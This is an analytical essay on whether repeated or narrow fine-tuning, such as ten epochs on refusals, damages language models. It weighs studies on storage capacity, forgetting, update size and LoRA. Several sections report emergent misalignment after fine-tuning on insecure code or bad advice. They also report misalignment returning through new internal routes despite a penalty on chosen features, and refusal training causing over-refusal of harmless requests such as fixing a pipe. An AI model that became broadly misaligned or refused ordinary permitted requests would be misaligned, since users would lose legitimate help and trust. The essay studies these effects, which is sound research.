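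The starting model would also need a weakness that repetition repairs. Developers often give safety training to a model that already follows instructions and finishes its answers. Carlsson and colleagues applied their fiction training to such models as well. In DeepSeek's base model, the share of distinct tokens in longer texts rose from 32 to 61 percent, but in the chat version it rose only from 56 to 63 percent. Both versions lost about one point on MMLU, even though the chat version had less to gain.

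The hardest condition to meet is that the habits a model picks up from repetition must be useful on every kind of request. Finishing an answer and avoiding loops meet this condition, so it does no harm if a model learns them from mathematics and applies them to holiday plans. Refusing is useful only on some requests, so if ten epochs on refusals strengthen a general habit as 32 epochs on reasoning traces did, the model will over-refuse, which the second view predicts from narrow data. This is more worrying because training on wrong solutions also worked, which suggests that repetition can teach the form of a response whether or not its content is right.

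The fourth view is more likely to hold for a set that pairs refusals with answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model then has to learn when to refuse, and in the description-length example, a second epoch on a mixed set was enough to give "refuse when harmful" the shorter total description. The reasoning experiments give some reason to expect that several epochs on such a set would help more than one.

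## Can a small safety set fill a model's storage?

The first view requires storage to be scarce, because memorized refusals can push out other knowledge only if the model lacks room for both. One version of the third view requires it too, since a model with room for everything wouldn't have to drop rare data. The second and fourth views could be true even of a model with plenty of space. Several groups have measured how many bits a model can hold, so arithmetic can mostly settle whether 1,000 refusals could fill it.

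### How many bits fit in a parameter

Morris and colleagues count memorization by comparing how many bits two models need to encode the same training example. A reference model stands for what general patterns alone would predict. If the trained model needs fewer bits than the reference, the difference is memorization:

m(x) = max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x)).

Suppose, hypothetically, that a refusal takes 60 bits to encode under the original model, 15 under a model trained on thousands of other refusals, and 10 under the model trained on this one. Training saved 50 bits. Measured against the model trained on other refusals, 5 of those bits are memorization, and the other 45 come from learning how refusals generally go.

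For ordinary text, the count depends on the reference, but random strings remove that problem. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 equally likely ones, so each token held 11 bits and each string 704. They trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on larger and larger sets of strings. The models stored the small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

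Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a lower figure of 2 bits per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies and calculated the fewest bits that any model would need to recall the facts as accurately as theirs did. Each person's facts, excluding the name, contain 47.6 bits. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3.

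The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues count every token of a random string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. When each biography kept the same wording throughout training, the models stored slightly fewer facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to capacity wasted on sentence structure. The amount of training also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures instead of 1,000. Morris and colleagues trained a model on a set of a million strings for about 2,000 passes.

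Neither group measured the capacity of a model close to 8 billion parameters, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) indirectly supports extrapolating to that size. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy on mostly obscure factual questions rose steadily with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though reasoning has improved a great deal. These results fit the idea that size limits how many facts a model can hold, but they don't give the limit in bits.

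### What junk data does to usable storage

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on mostly junk data. Only an eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies. In most runs, the rest described 100 million other people, so many that the models learned almost nothing about any of them. The table compares how much useful knowledge these models stored with how much was stored by models that saw each useful biography 100 times and no junk.

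| Junk (7/8 of the tokens) | Exposures to each useful biography | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 77% |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 50% |
| 100 million people, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | 100% |
| 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |

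Repeating the useful data recovered most of the loss. This favours the third view's remedy. To retain a small safety set mixed into a large amount of other text, a model may need to see the set many times or with a marker that sets it apart.

The last row counts against the first view. The facts about 1,000 people contain about 48,000 bits, and each person appeared in training many thousands of times. This heavily repeated material made up seven eighths of training but did not measurably reduce the useful knowledge the models stored. However, the biographies varied in wording and the useful ones stayed in the mixture throughout, and fine-tuning on refusals alone has neither protection.

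The 20-fold loss in the first row is also hard to explain by full storage, because the models had stored hardly any of the junk. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the effect as slower learning of the useful data.

### The sum for 1,000 refusals

Suppose each of the 1,000 refusals has 100 tokens, twice as many as in the earlier examples, and the model needs an average of 1 bit to encode each token before fine-tuning. The set then contains 100,000 bits. An 8-billion-parameter model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter can hold about 29 billion bits, or 288,000 times as much.

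The result hardly depends on the assumption of 1 bit per token. If every token were a random choice from a vocabulary of 128,000, each would take 17 bits, and the set would still fit into the model 17,000 times. Training for more epochs doesn't change the result either, because a model can't store more information about a set than the set contains.

A defender of the first view could answer that the model has no free space, since pretraining on trillions of tokens has already filled it. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) makes the related point that fine-tuning all the weights adds no storage, so anything new goes into the bits that already hold the model. In that case, 100,000 bits of refusals would replace about 100,000 bits of something else. If those bits held biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, the model would forget about 2,100 of the 336 million people it could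 store at 2 bits per parameter, a loss that no ordinary test would detect.

The model may not need to store even that much. Chlon and Huang derive an exact formula for how many bits fine-tuning saves, on average, when the model meets a new query:

saving = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the saving from correcting the model's overall probability for each answer, which requires no information about the particular query. Decoding loss is the waste from using stored information badly. Suppose every harmful request in a test should be refused, and the original model gives refusal a probability of 1/4. Raising that to 1 saves 2 bits per request, all from prior repair. A change that takes almost no storage can therefore alter the answer to every request, which is much closer to the second view than to the first.

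### The sum for a LoRA adapter

LoRA's added weights, often called an adapter, can store much less than the full model. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method on adapters and found that they store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a small model. The narrowest adapters (width 1) stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per weight on two Qwen2.5 models. An adapter of width 16 on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million weights, so at 2 bits each it can hold about 80 million bits.

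| What training changes | Estimated storage | Share taken by 100,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 29 billion bits | 0.0003% |
| Width-16 adapter, 7 billion parameters | 80 million bits | 0.13% |
| Width-1 adapter, 7 billion parameters | 5 million bits | 2% |
| Width-1 adapter, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 million bits | 8% |
| Width-3 adapter on attention layers only, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2 million bits | 46% |

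The two estimates for 7-billion-parameter models extrapolate from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The figure in the last row is low because adapters on attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored much less than adapters on the other main layers. The adapter in that row was also sensitive to the learning rate and stored nothing at a higher one.

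A safety set could therefore fill a very small adapter on a very small model. The adapter would then fail to store some of the refusals. Contrary to the first view, it couldn't overwrite knowledge of tax law in the original weights, because those weights stay fixed.

### How much ordinary fine-tuning stores

Tan and colleagues also measured how much of this space ordinary fine-tuning uses. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 three-digit additions for three epochs, which raised accuracy on new additions from 77 percent to about 95 percent. To measure what the adapter had stored about those particular sums, they took the difference between the bits it saved on them and the bits it saved on new ones, then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. The remainder was about 193 bits, or a tenth of a bit per example, in an adapter with room for more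 than 4 million bits.

Addition follows a rule, so there was little to memorize. In another task, the researchers planted eight-digit numbers that the model could learn only by memorizing them. Each number contains 26.4 bits of information.

| Appearances in the training set | Times seen over three epochs | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 48 | 23.8 |

Repetition does fill storage, as the first view holds. If unpredictable wording in refusals behaves like these numbers, ten epochs could be enough to store a good part of it. But the amount stored is still limited to what 1,000 refusals contain. When Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the adapter stored none of the numbers, because the model never produced one by chance, so it was never rewarded for one.

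### Damage that storage doesn't explain

Storage also doesn't adequately explain Hernandez and colleagues' pretraining result. The 0.3 billion bits of repeated text would fill only about a tenth of the 800-million-parameter model's storage, yet the model performed like one half its size. The loss of useful training to repeated text can't explain the result either. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the model did much worse than it would have if the repeated tenth of its training had been left out.

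The damage to copying pointed to interference rather than lost space, and fine-tuning experiments on facts give stronger reasons to suspect interference. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught new facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a width-1 adapter for ten epochs. They then asked it roughly 21,000 questions and scored how often its answers got worse, for example from always right to sometimes right. The score was 0.053 after one new fact, 0.245 after 10 and 0.195 after 500.

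If storage were the problem, training on 500 facts should have done more harm than training on 10, but it didn't. Ten short answers contain perhaps a few hundred bits, while by Tan and colleagues' figures the adapter could hold millions. The model seems to have learned to overuse certain answers rather than run out of storage. After training on the ten facts, it gave about half as many different answers as before, and it answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times. It also stopped declining to answer, whereas the original model had declined about 15 percent of the questions. The damage varied a lot between training mixtures, so the figures for ten facts may not apply to other sets.

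Models can also lose old knowledge before they learn much that is new. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports this for models pretrained on facts about one group of individuals and then fine-tuned on another. Performance on the original individuals collapsed in the first few hundred steps, when the models had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new individuals, as a storage account would predict, but that account wouldn't predict a collapse so early. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may disrupt the attention patterns that retrieve facts while leaving the facts mostly intact, or that learning new associations may corrupt old ones. Fine-tuning on some of the original individuals caused no such collapse.

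Refusal training makes lost storage even harder to identify. Li estimates that refusal policies can hide tens of percentage points of factual accuracy in heavily safety-trained models.

### What a short training run can reach

The best reply for the first view is that total storage is the wrong limit to consider, because a model with room for 29 billion bits might be able to use only a tiny part of it in a short fine-tuning run. Morris and colleagues needed a million steps to fill their models, whereas ten epochs on 1,000 refusals take about 80 steps.

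There is good evidence that training often leaves storage unused. Even after a million steps, Morris and colleagues' two largest sets of random strings had filled only about 80 and 55 percent of one model's capacity. An adapter with room for more than 4 million bits stored only 60 percent of the 950 bits in Tan and colleagues' eight-digit numbers. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to memorize a phone book using an adapter of width 64. With ordinary training, the model recalled 59 percent of the entries exactly. Concentrating training on the tokens it had not yet learned raised this to 100 percent with an adapter of the same size.

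The reply also brings the storage estimate for the pretraining result much closer to the loss of half the model's effective size. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures, and Hernandez and colleagues' most harmful run repeated its sample about 100 times. At 1 bit per parameter, the 800-million-parameter model could hold 0.8 billion bits, and the repeated text would take up more than a third of that instead of a tenth. This is only a rough guide because the 1-bit figure comes from a different kind of data.

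Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, gives the distinction a mathematical form. A network's total capacity depends on every possible setting of its weights. Local redundancy considers only the settings that one small training step could reach from the current weights, given any data, and it is high when those settings make very different predictions. For a step of size ε, Cheng proves that it is at least about

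ε · E[‖∇L‖²],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on made-up inputs whose labels come from the network's own predictions. A network can have a large total capacity and a small local redundancy if its gradients have become weak.

Cheng tested the measure on an image network that learned up to 3,000 tasks in sequence. The measure predicted accuracy on the next ten tasks better than the alternatives, but the correlation was only 0.09 after controlling for the number of tasks already learned. The other experiments used time series. Nobody has used this measure to estimate how many bits a language model could store in 80 adjustments.

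Even if that number is small, the model won't necessarily lose what it knows. It already has its general knowledge when fine-tuning starts, so it would learn less about the refusals from a limited run.

The first view can explain lost knowledge only if the weights that a short fine-tuning run can most easily change are ones that other abilities depend on, and the run can't reach unused space. That is plausible, and it would explain how ten facts could do so much damage. But storage would then no longer be the scarce resource. The harm would depend on which weights change and by how much, so a set containing very few bits could do as much damage as a large one.

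A larger model would not necessarily be safer from repetition either. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found that repetition during pretraining harmed larger models more. If the harm came from full storage, extra parameters should have reduced it.

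## Is the cause repetition, narrow data or the size of the update?

Training on 1,000 refusals for ten epochs instead of one shows the model each text ten times, gives it ten times as many updates from equally narrow data, and probably moves its weights further from where they started. Any damage could come from the repetition, the narrow data or the size of the update. A developer could address repetition by writing ten wordings of every refusal, narrow data by adding other kinds of request, and a large update by lowering the learning rate and stopping sooner.

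To tell the causes apart, an experiment has to change one and hold the others constant. For example, showing a model 10,000 different refusals once gives as many updates as showing it 1,000 refusals ten times, but without repeats. Few experiments include comparisons like this.

### Forgetting as interference

Fine-tuning can damage an old ability even when storage is plentiful, because the loss on the refusals gives no credit for keeping anything else.

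In a toy example, a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. The old ability depends only on a, and its loss is (a − 1)², which starts at 0. The new task has the loss (a + b − 3)². Ordinary training on the new task raises a and b equally, because raising either one lowers the new loss at the same rate. Both weights finish at 1.5, which solves the new task but raises the old loss to 0.25. Raising only b, to 2, would have solved the new task without damaging the old ability.

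This is usually called interference. If each epoch closes half of the remaining gap, the loss on the old task is 0.06 after one epoch, 0.14 after two and 0.25 after ten. Most of the damage comes early, and it levels off once the model fits the new task.

Something similar holds for networks with billions of weights. If the old loss is near a minimum, a small change δ to the weights raises it by about

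½ δᵀHδ,

where H describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Doubling the change quadruples the damage, and a change in a steep direction costs more than one of the same length in a flat direction. The number of epochs does not appear in the formula. Repetition matters here only through the size and direction of δ.

### A large enough update does damage by itself

Adding random noise to a model's weights isolates the size of the update, because it involves no fine-tuning data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added noise to small models (15 million to 90 million parameters, pretrained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens) and measured how well they still predicted web text. More noise made predictions worse, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning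 rate gave the same pattern.

Springer and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network that learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². It also makes the network more sensitive to noise, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. If d is 10 and γ² is 0.01, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and adds 0.1 through noise, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01 and adds 0.02, so learning it does more harm than good. Long pretraining keeps adding weak features like this until the fine-tuned model is worse than it would have been with less pretraining.

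"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports signs of this effect in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. After the same instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on a set of science questions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but it had seen far less text per parameter. Llama-3-8B, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, is much closer to OLMo-1B in text per parameter. Nobody has shown that this ratio is the right measure, though, so it is hard to say how fragile any particular modern model is.

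### Broad misbehaviour after a single epoch

A narrow dataset can have broad effects without repetition. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models for one epoch on 5,400 examples of insecure code, using LoRA. The models came from four families and had 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on secure code. They had every model complete 240 neutral sentence openings on subjects such as power, violence and obedience, and another model scored the completions.

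Two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did significantly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code in both of their runs. Three others did so in one run. No model was trained on any example more than once.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training and looked for the last copy that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. Across the seven affected runs, that copy had already learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. In five of the seven, it had learned at least 90 percent, so stopping there would have avoided the misbehaviour with little loss of coding skill. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after eight updates, the same number as in one epoch on the 1,000 refusals.

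Stopping early worked much less well when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models did worse on the sentence test, on average after they had learned 39 percent of the task, and none could learn 90 percent of it without this decline. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to bad medical advice already being close in subject to test items about harming people. Refusals may behave similarly, in which case stopping refusal training early might prevent side effects on requests unlike the training data but do little about refusals of harmless requests that resemble it.

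None of these runs included a second epoch, so we can't tell whether one would have made matters worse. The 5,400 examples also taught the same lesson in different words, so the models trained on it many times without repeating any text. A run stopped after eight updates has changed the weights less than a full run, but it has also used only a fifth of the examples.

A separate run on OpenAI's GPT-4o comes closer to isolating the effect of update size. It used the same data but made smaller updates, with a learning rate 3 percent of the default. The model still learned the coding task, keeping 97.7 percent of its performance, but 76.5 percent of the misalignment disappeared.

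Zhang and colleagues, who judged learning by the training loss, found no such gap between learning the task and misbehaving elsewhere in any of their 29 learning schedules. The two results can both be right, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured how often the model wrote insecure code, and that rate may come close to its peak while the training loss is still falling. They also could have missed a small decline in their safe copies, which counted as safe only because 720 scored completions showed no significant difference.

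The kind of data matters as well as the amount. The secure-code runs had as many examples and updates as the insecure ones. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) kept the content of several training sets and changed only the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions that return the advice as text. The new examples looked less like the test questions, and the rate of misaligned answers dropped by 52.5 percent on average. Neither comparison measured how far the weights moved, which could still account for part of the difference.

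### More epochs on the same data

Studies that add epochs change both repetition and the size of the update at the same time. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B after 3 and after 10 epochs of training on 100,000 worked mathematics problems.

| Test | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems like those in training | 75.6% | 76.4% |
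| The same problems with a harmless introductory sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six less similar sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Science and mathematics questions from MMLU (one of the six) | 17.9% | 12.0% |

On familiar problems, the extra epochs appear harmless. But after them, the model's perplexity on the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high, and its answers were less varied. When each version had three or more attempts at a problem, the earlier one was more likely to solve it at least once. Ruan and colleagues recommend one to four epochs for this reason. The losses were modest, however. Even the less similar tests were about mathematics and science, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model's manners or values.

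A lower learning rate delayed the change but did not prevent it. At a tenth of the original rate, perplexity was still fairly low after 10 epochs, but by 20 it had reached a level similar to that at the original rate. One would expect this if the total distance the weights move matters more than the number of times the model is trained on a text.

Another of their experiments shows that repetition does not have to do this damage. They multiplied the loss on each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token with a probability of 0.9 counts for a tenth of its usual loss. After 10 epochs, the model trained this way averaged 60.9 percent on the six less similar sets, compared with 58.1 percent after ordinary training on the same texts, repeated equally often. The harm therefore seems to come partly from pushing the probabilities of familiar tokens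 ever closer to 1. This change to the loss might work well for stock refusal phrases, which become familiar very quickly, but nobody has tried it on them.

Late in training, the examples that still have much loss left may be the odd ones. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, found that after the first 100 updates of an image classifier, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the loss. To see whether the classifier was memorizing them, they trained 40 models per dataset and left some examples out of each at random. They then calculated

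mem(x) = (average confidence in the right answer to x when x was in the training set) − (average confidence when it was not).

This score never exceeded 0.01 for easy examples, but for hard ones it rose from 0.21 after 256 updates to 0.45 after 2,048. In a set of 1,000 refusals, most of the effect of the later epochs might similarly come from a few refusals with unusual wording, or from some that the developer labelled badly.

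Horoi and colleagues merged seven versions of T5-Base, a small language model, by combining their weights. Each version had been trained on a different language task. Between 256 and 2,048 updates, the separate models' average accuracy rose from 78.2 to 81.9 percent, but the merged model lost at least 2.4 points under every merging method except plain averaging, because the changes for different tasks increasingly conflicted. Merged models also forgot hard examples far more often than easy ones. However, leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged classifiers worse, so some of what the models learned from those examples was useful.

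Longer training can also undo a safeguard. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 features inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could switch misaligned behaviour on or off. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and penalized any change in these features towards misalignment. After one epoch without the penalty, 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated test prompts were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21 percent. A strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the answers then made no sense.

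The misalignment came back with more epochs. At a penalty strength of 3,000, about 32 percent of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalized features were still suppressed, but the model now produced the same behaviour through other internal routes. Misalignment returned even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze every layer after the one they were penalizing. It stayed lower when they also blocked the newly found features.

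The second epoch repeated the examples and also roughly doubled the amount of training, so either change could have brought the misalignment back. Training on 5,900 new examples of bad advice instead might have brought it back just as quickly, but there was no comparison run to test this.

### The same number of updates, with and without repeats

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) separates the effect of repeating texts from the effect of having few different problems. Each run trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, for 140 updates at the same batch size and learning rate. One version used a single solution to each of 579 problems and repeated it about eight times. Another used 4,480 solutions to different problems once each. A third repeated the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution nearly every time.

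The three versions performed equally well after this training. Sheikh then trained them on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics and tested them again on competition problems.

| Reasoning training | Before later training | After one epoch of instructions | After 20 updates at three times the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% |
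| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| 579 problems, new solutions each time | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |

Training on few problems did no harm as long as the solutions kept changing, so repeating the same texts must have caused the fragility. A copy of the model saved after about three passes through the data was not fragile. The damage was easy to repair, since five updates on 160 new reasoning examples closed 98 percent of the gap. The later training had therefore suppressed the model's reasoning rather than erased it.

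The version trained on repeated solutions shifted further from the original model than the version trained on new ones, even though both received the same number of updates. It gave the original model's solutions about 10 percent less probability per token, while the other version had hardly shifted. To test whether this shift was the cause, Sheikh trained a model once on unusually typical solutions. Its predictions shifted three quarters as far as those of the version with repeats, yet its reasoning survived the later training. The shift alone is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of reasoning in the version with repeats, although reasoning might fail only after a shift larger than three quarters of that size.

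This is the best evidence that repetition matters in its own right, and it suggests that testing a model straight after fine-tuning can miss the problem. However, the skill that became fragile was the one the repeated examples had trained. For refusals, the nearest equivalent would be safety behaviour that wears off quickly when someone fine-tunes the model again, which is closer to the third view than to the fear that refusals crowd out coding. The size of the effect also varied widely, with the extra loss ranging from 12.6 to 61.1 points in repeat experiments with the harsher instruction training. When the model was trained on a task it could not already do within the allowed length (multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7), the main harm from repetition was that the model learned less.

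O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well a model retains earlier facts as it learns new ones. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. For each fact, the model saw either the same statement repeated in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples that reworded the fact, asked about it or drew a consequence from it. By the end, it correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts after training on the repeated statements and 46 percent after training on the varied examples.

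The difference came from how the model learned the later facts. In a further test, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, choosing the method for the first fact and the method for the later ten separately.

| How the first fact was taught | First fact kept after ten repeated statements | First fact kept after ten facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
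| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

So repetitive new training can damage older knowledge, however well the model had learned it. But traces of the older facts remained. Even when the model could no longer use a fact at all, the statement of that fact typically kept 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained in training. Most of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later, much as the model in the last section kept answering "Alençon".

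These results bear more directly than Sheikh's on the worry about crowding out, but they don't isolate the effect of repetition, because the repeated statements also moved the weights further than the same number of updates on varied examples. Varied examples didn't fully protect the model's general abilities either. After twenty facts taught this way, its average score on a small test of those abilities had fallen from 81 to 62 percent.

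### Mixing in general data, limiting drift and using LoRA

If forgetting is interference, a little old data should go a long way. In the example with two weights, suppose that 1 percent of the loss comes from the old task. The total is then

0.99(a + b − 3)² + 0.01(a − 1)²,

which is lowest when a is 1 and b is 2. Both tasks are perfect there, so with enough training the old ability recovers completely. The small share works because some solution suits both tasks, and the old data only has to tip the balance towards it.

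*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) found that including 1 percent of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture was enough to prevent models from forgetting the pretraining set. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports much less forgetting when pretraining data is mixed in. In its baseline fine-tuning runs, models could be trained on the specialist data up to 64 times before they overfitted to it. Sheikh's fragile model benefited too. When 6.25 percent of each batch in a gentle later stage came from its original solutions, it lost 1.1 points more than the version trained without repeats, compared with 13.1 points more when those solutions were left out.

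Those measurements cover only text loss and mathematical accuracy, and mixing may protect behaviour less well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard test questions. But misaligned answers returned when an instruction at the start of the conversation resembled the coding data, and they became more common as the share of insecure code grew. This resembles the shortcut that Mai and Kaczér found with bad advice, so mixing ordinary chat into refusal training might not prevent over-refusal on topics that sound dangerous.

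Penalizing drift means adding a term to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their original values. In the two-weight example, adding 2(a − 1)² + 2(b − 1)² to the new loss stops both weights at 1.25. The old loss is then 0.06 instead of 0.25, but the loss on the new task is 0.25 instead of zero. Springer and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for their linear network, where a stronger penalty delays when longer pretraining starts to hurt but worsens performance on the new task.

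A penalty on a alone would protect the old ability with no trade-off. In a real model, it is hard to know what to protect. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on 20 chosen features gave a better trade-off than a general penalty on changes to the model's predictions, until further epochs of training bypassed it. O'Neill and colleagues tried another targeted penalty, which pushes each new LoRA update into directions that earlier updates had not used. It cut the overlap between updates by more than half, but accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

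LoRA is weak protection against this harm. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, perplexity rose later with LoRA than when they trained all the weights. But most of the harm described above, including the broad misbehaviour after one epoch and the fragile reasoning, happened in models trained with LoRA. Overtraining also harmed merged LoRA models more than merged models that had all their weights trained. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the choice between repeated and varied examples mattered both with LoRA and when they trained all the weights.

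### What each study varied

None of the experiments in the table trained a model on a set of refusals.

| Study | Repeats of the same text | Variety or kind of data | Size of the update | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and colleagues | Not varied | No data in the noise test | Varied directly | Prediction of web text |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | None | Secure code, insecure code or medical advice | Varied by stopping early and by learning rate | Broad behaviour |
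| Li and colleagues | Not varied | Format varied, content fixed | Not matched | Broad behaviour |
| Ruan and colleagues | Varied | Fixed | Grew with the epochs; learning rate also varied | Less similar problems, robustness, diversity |
| Horoi and colleagues | Grew with training length | Fixed, except when they removed hard examples | Grew with training length | Merged models |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Varied | Fixed | Grew with the epochs | Broad behaviour |
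| Sheikh | Varied | Number of problems varied separately | Same number of updates; shift in predictions partly controlled | The trained skill, after later training |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Varied | Varied along with the repeats | Larger with repeats | Facts learned earlier |
| Bethune and colleagues | Not isolated | Share of pretraining data varied | Not isolated | Prediction of pretraining text |
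| *Conditional misalignment* | Not isolated | Share of harmless data varied | Not isolated | Behaviour in contexts like the training data |

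## How far refusal training spreads to harmless requests

Refusal training can change how a model answers harmless requests. Kim and Kim fine-tuned several models for ten epochs on their mix of refusals and ordinary examples, then asked one of them how to fix a crack in a pipe. The model apologized, explained that a language model has no physical abilities, and recommended a plumber.

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process. The score depends on what counts as an answer. On one set of these requests, an ordinary automatic judge counted 81 percent of a model's responses as answers. A stricter judge, which treated evasive responses as refusals, counted 71 percent, and human judges counted 74 percent. Percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

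Three more studies add to the evidence from Kim and Kim, from *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, and from Wang and colleagues, who built *STAR-1*. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, compared different kinds of harmless data to mix with refusals. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used preference training, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same request and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, trained models on harmless requests that look harmful, paired with careful answers and no outright refusals.

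| Study | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share of examples | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 256 refusals | 1,024 general | 20% | 10 |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood* | 1,000 refusals | 20,000 general | 5% | 3 or 4 |
| Xue and colleagues | Refusals (—) | About 22,000 general, or 248 matched | — | — |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 safe answers with reasoning | None | 100% | 5 |
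| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Up to 6,410 preference pairs | None | 100% | — |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,300 look-alikes with careful answers | 12,000 general | 10% | — |

A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure. The shares are based on the number of examples, so the mixing ratios would be different in tokens. The next table gives the main results.

| Study and model | Safety | Harmless look-alikes | General ability |
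|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, Llama-3.1-8B | Answered 2% of harmful requests | Answered 40% | 54% on six tests, no baseline |
| *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Qwen2.5-7B | 95% of responses to harmful requests were safe | Answered 72% | 65% on five tests, no baseline |
| Xue and colleagues, uncensored Llama-3-8B with general data | Harmful requests answered fell from 83% to 0.5% | Refusals rose from 17% to 99.9% | Not measured |
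| Wang and colleagues, five models | Rose by 40 points | Scored 68.9% (two models) | Fell by 1.1 points |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, four models | Successful attacks fell by 10 to 30 points | Refusals steady in three models, above 20% in Llama-3.1-70B | Multiple-choice scores steady |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Rose from 98.3% to 98.8% | Useful answers rose from 45% to 65% | MMLU rose from 52.2% to 54.0% |

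All the models trained on refusals became safe or at least safer, and none showed a large loss of knowledge. They varied greatly in how often they answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Refusing becomes more likely on ordinary requests too

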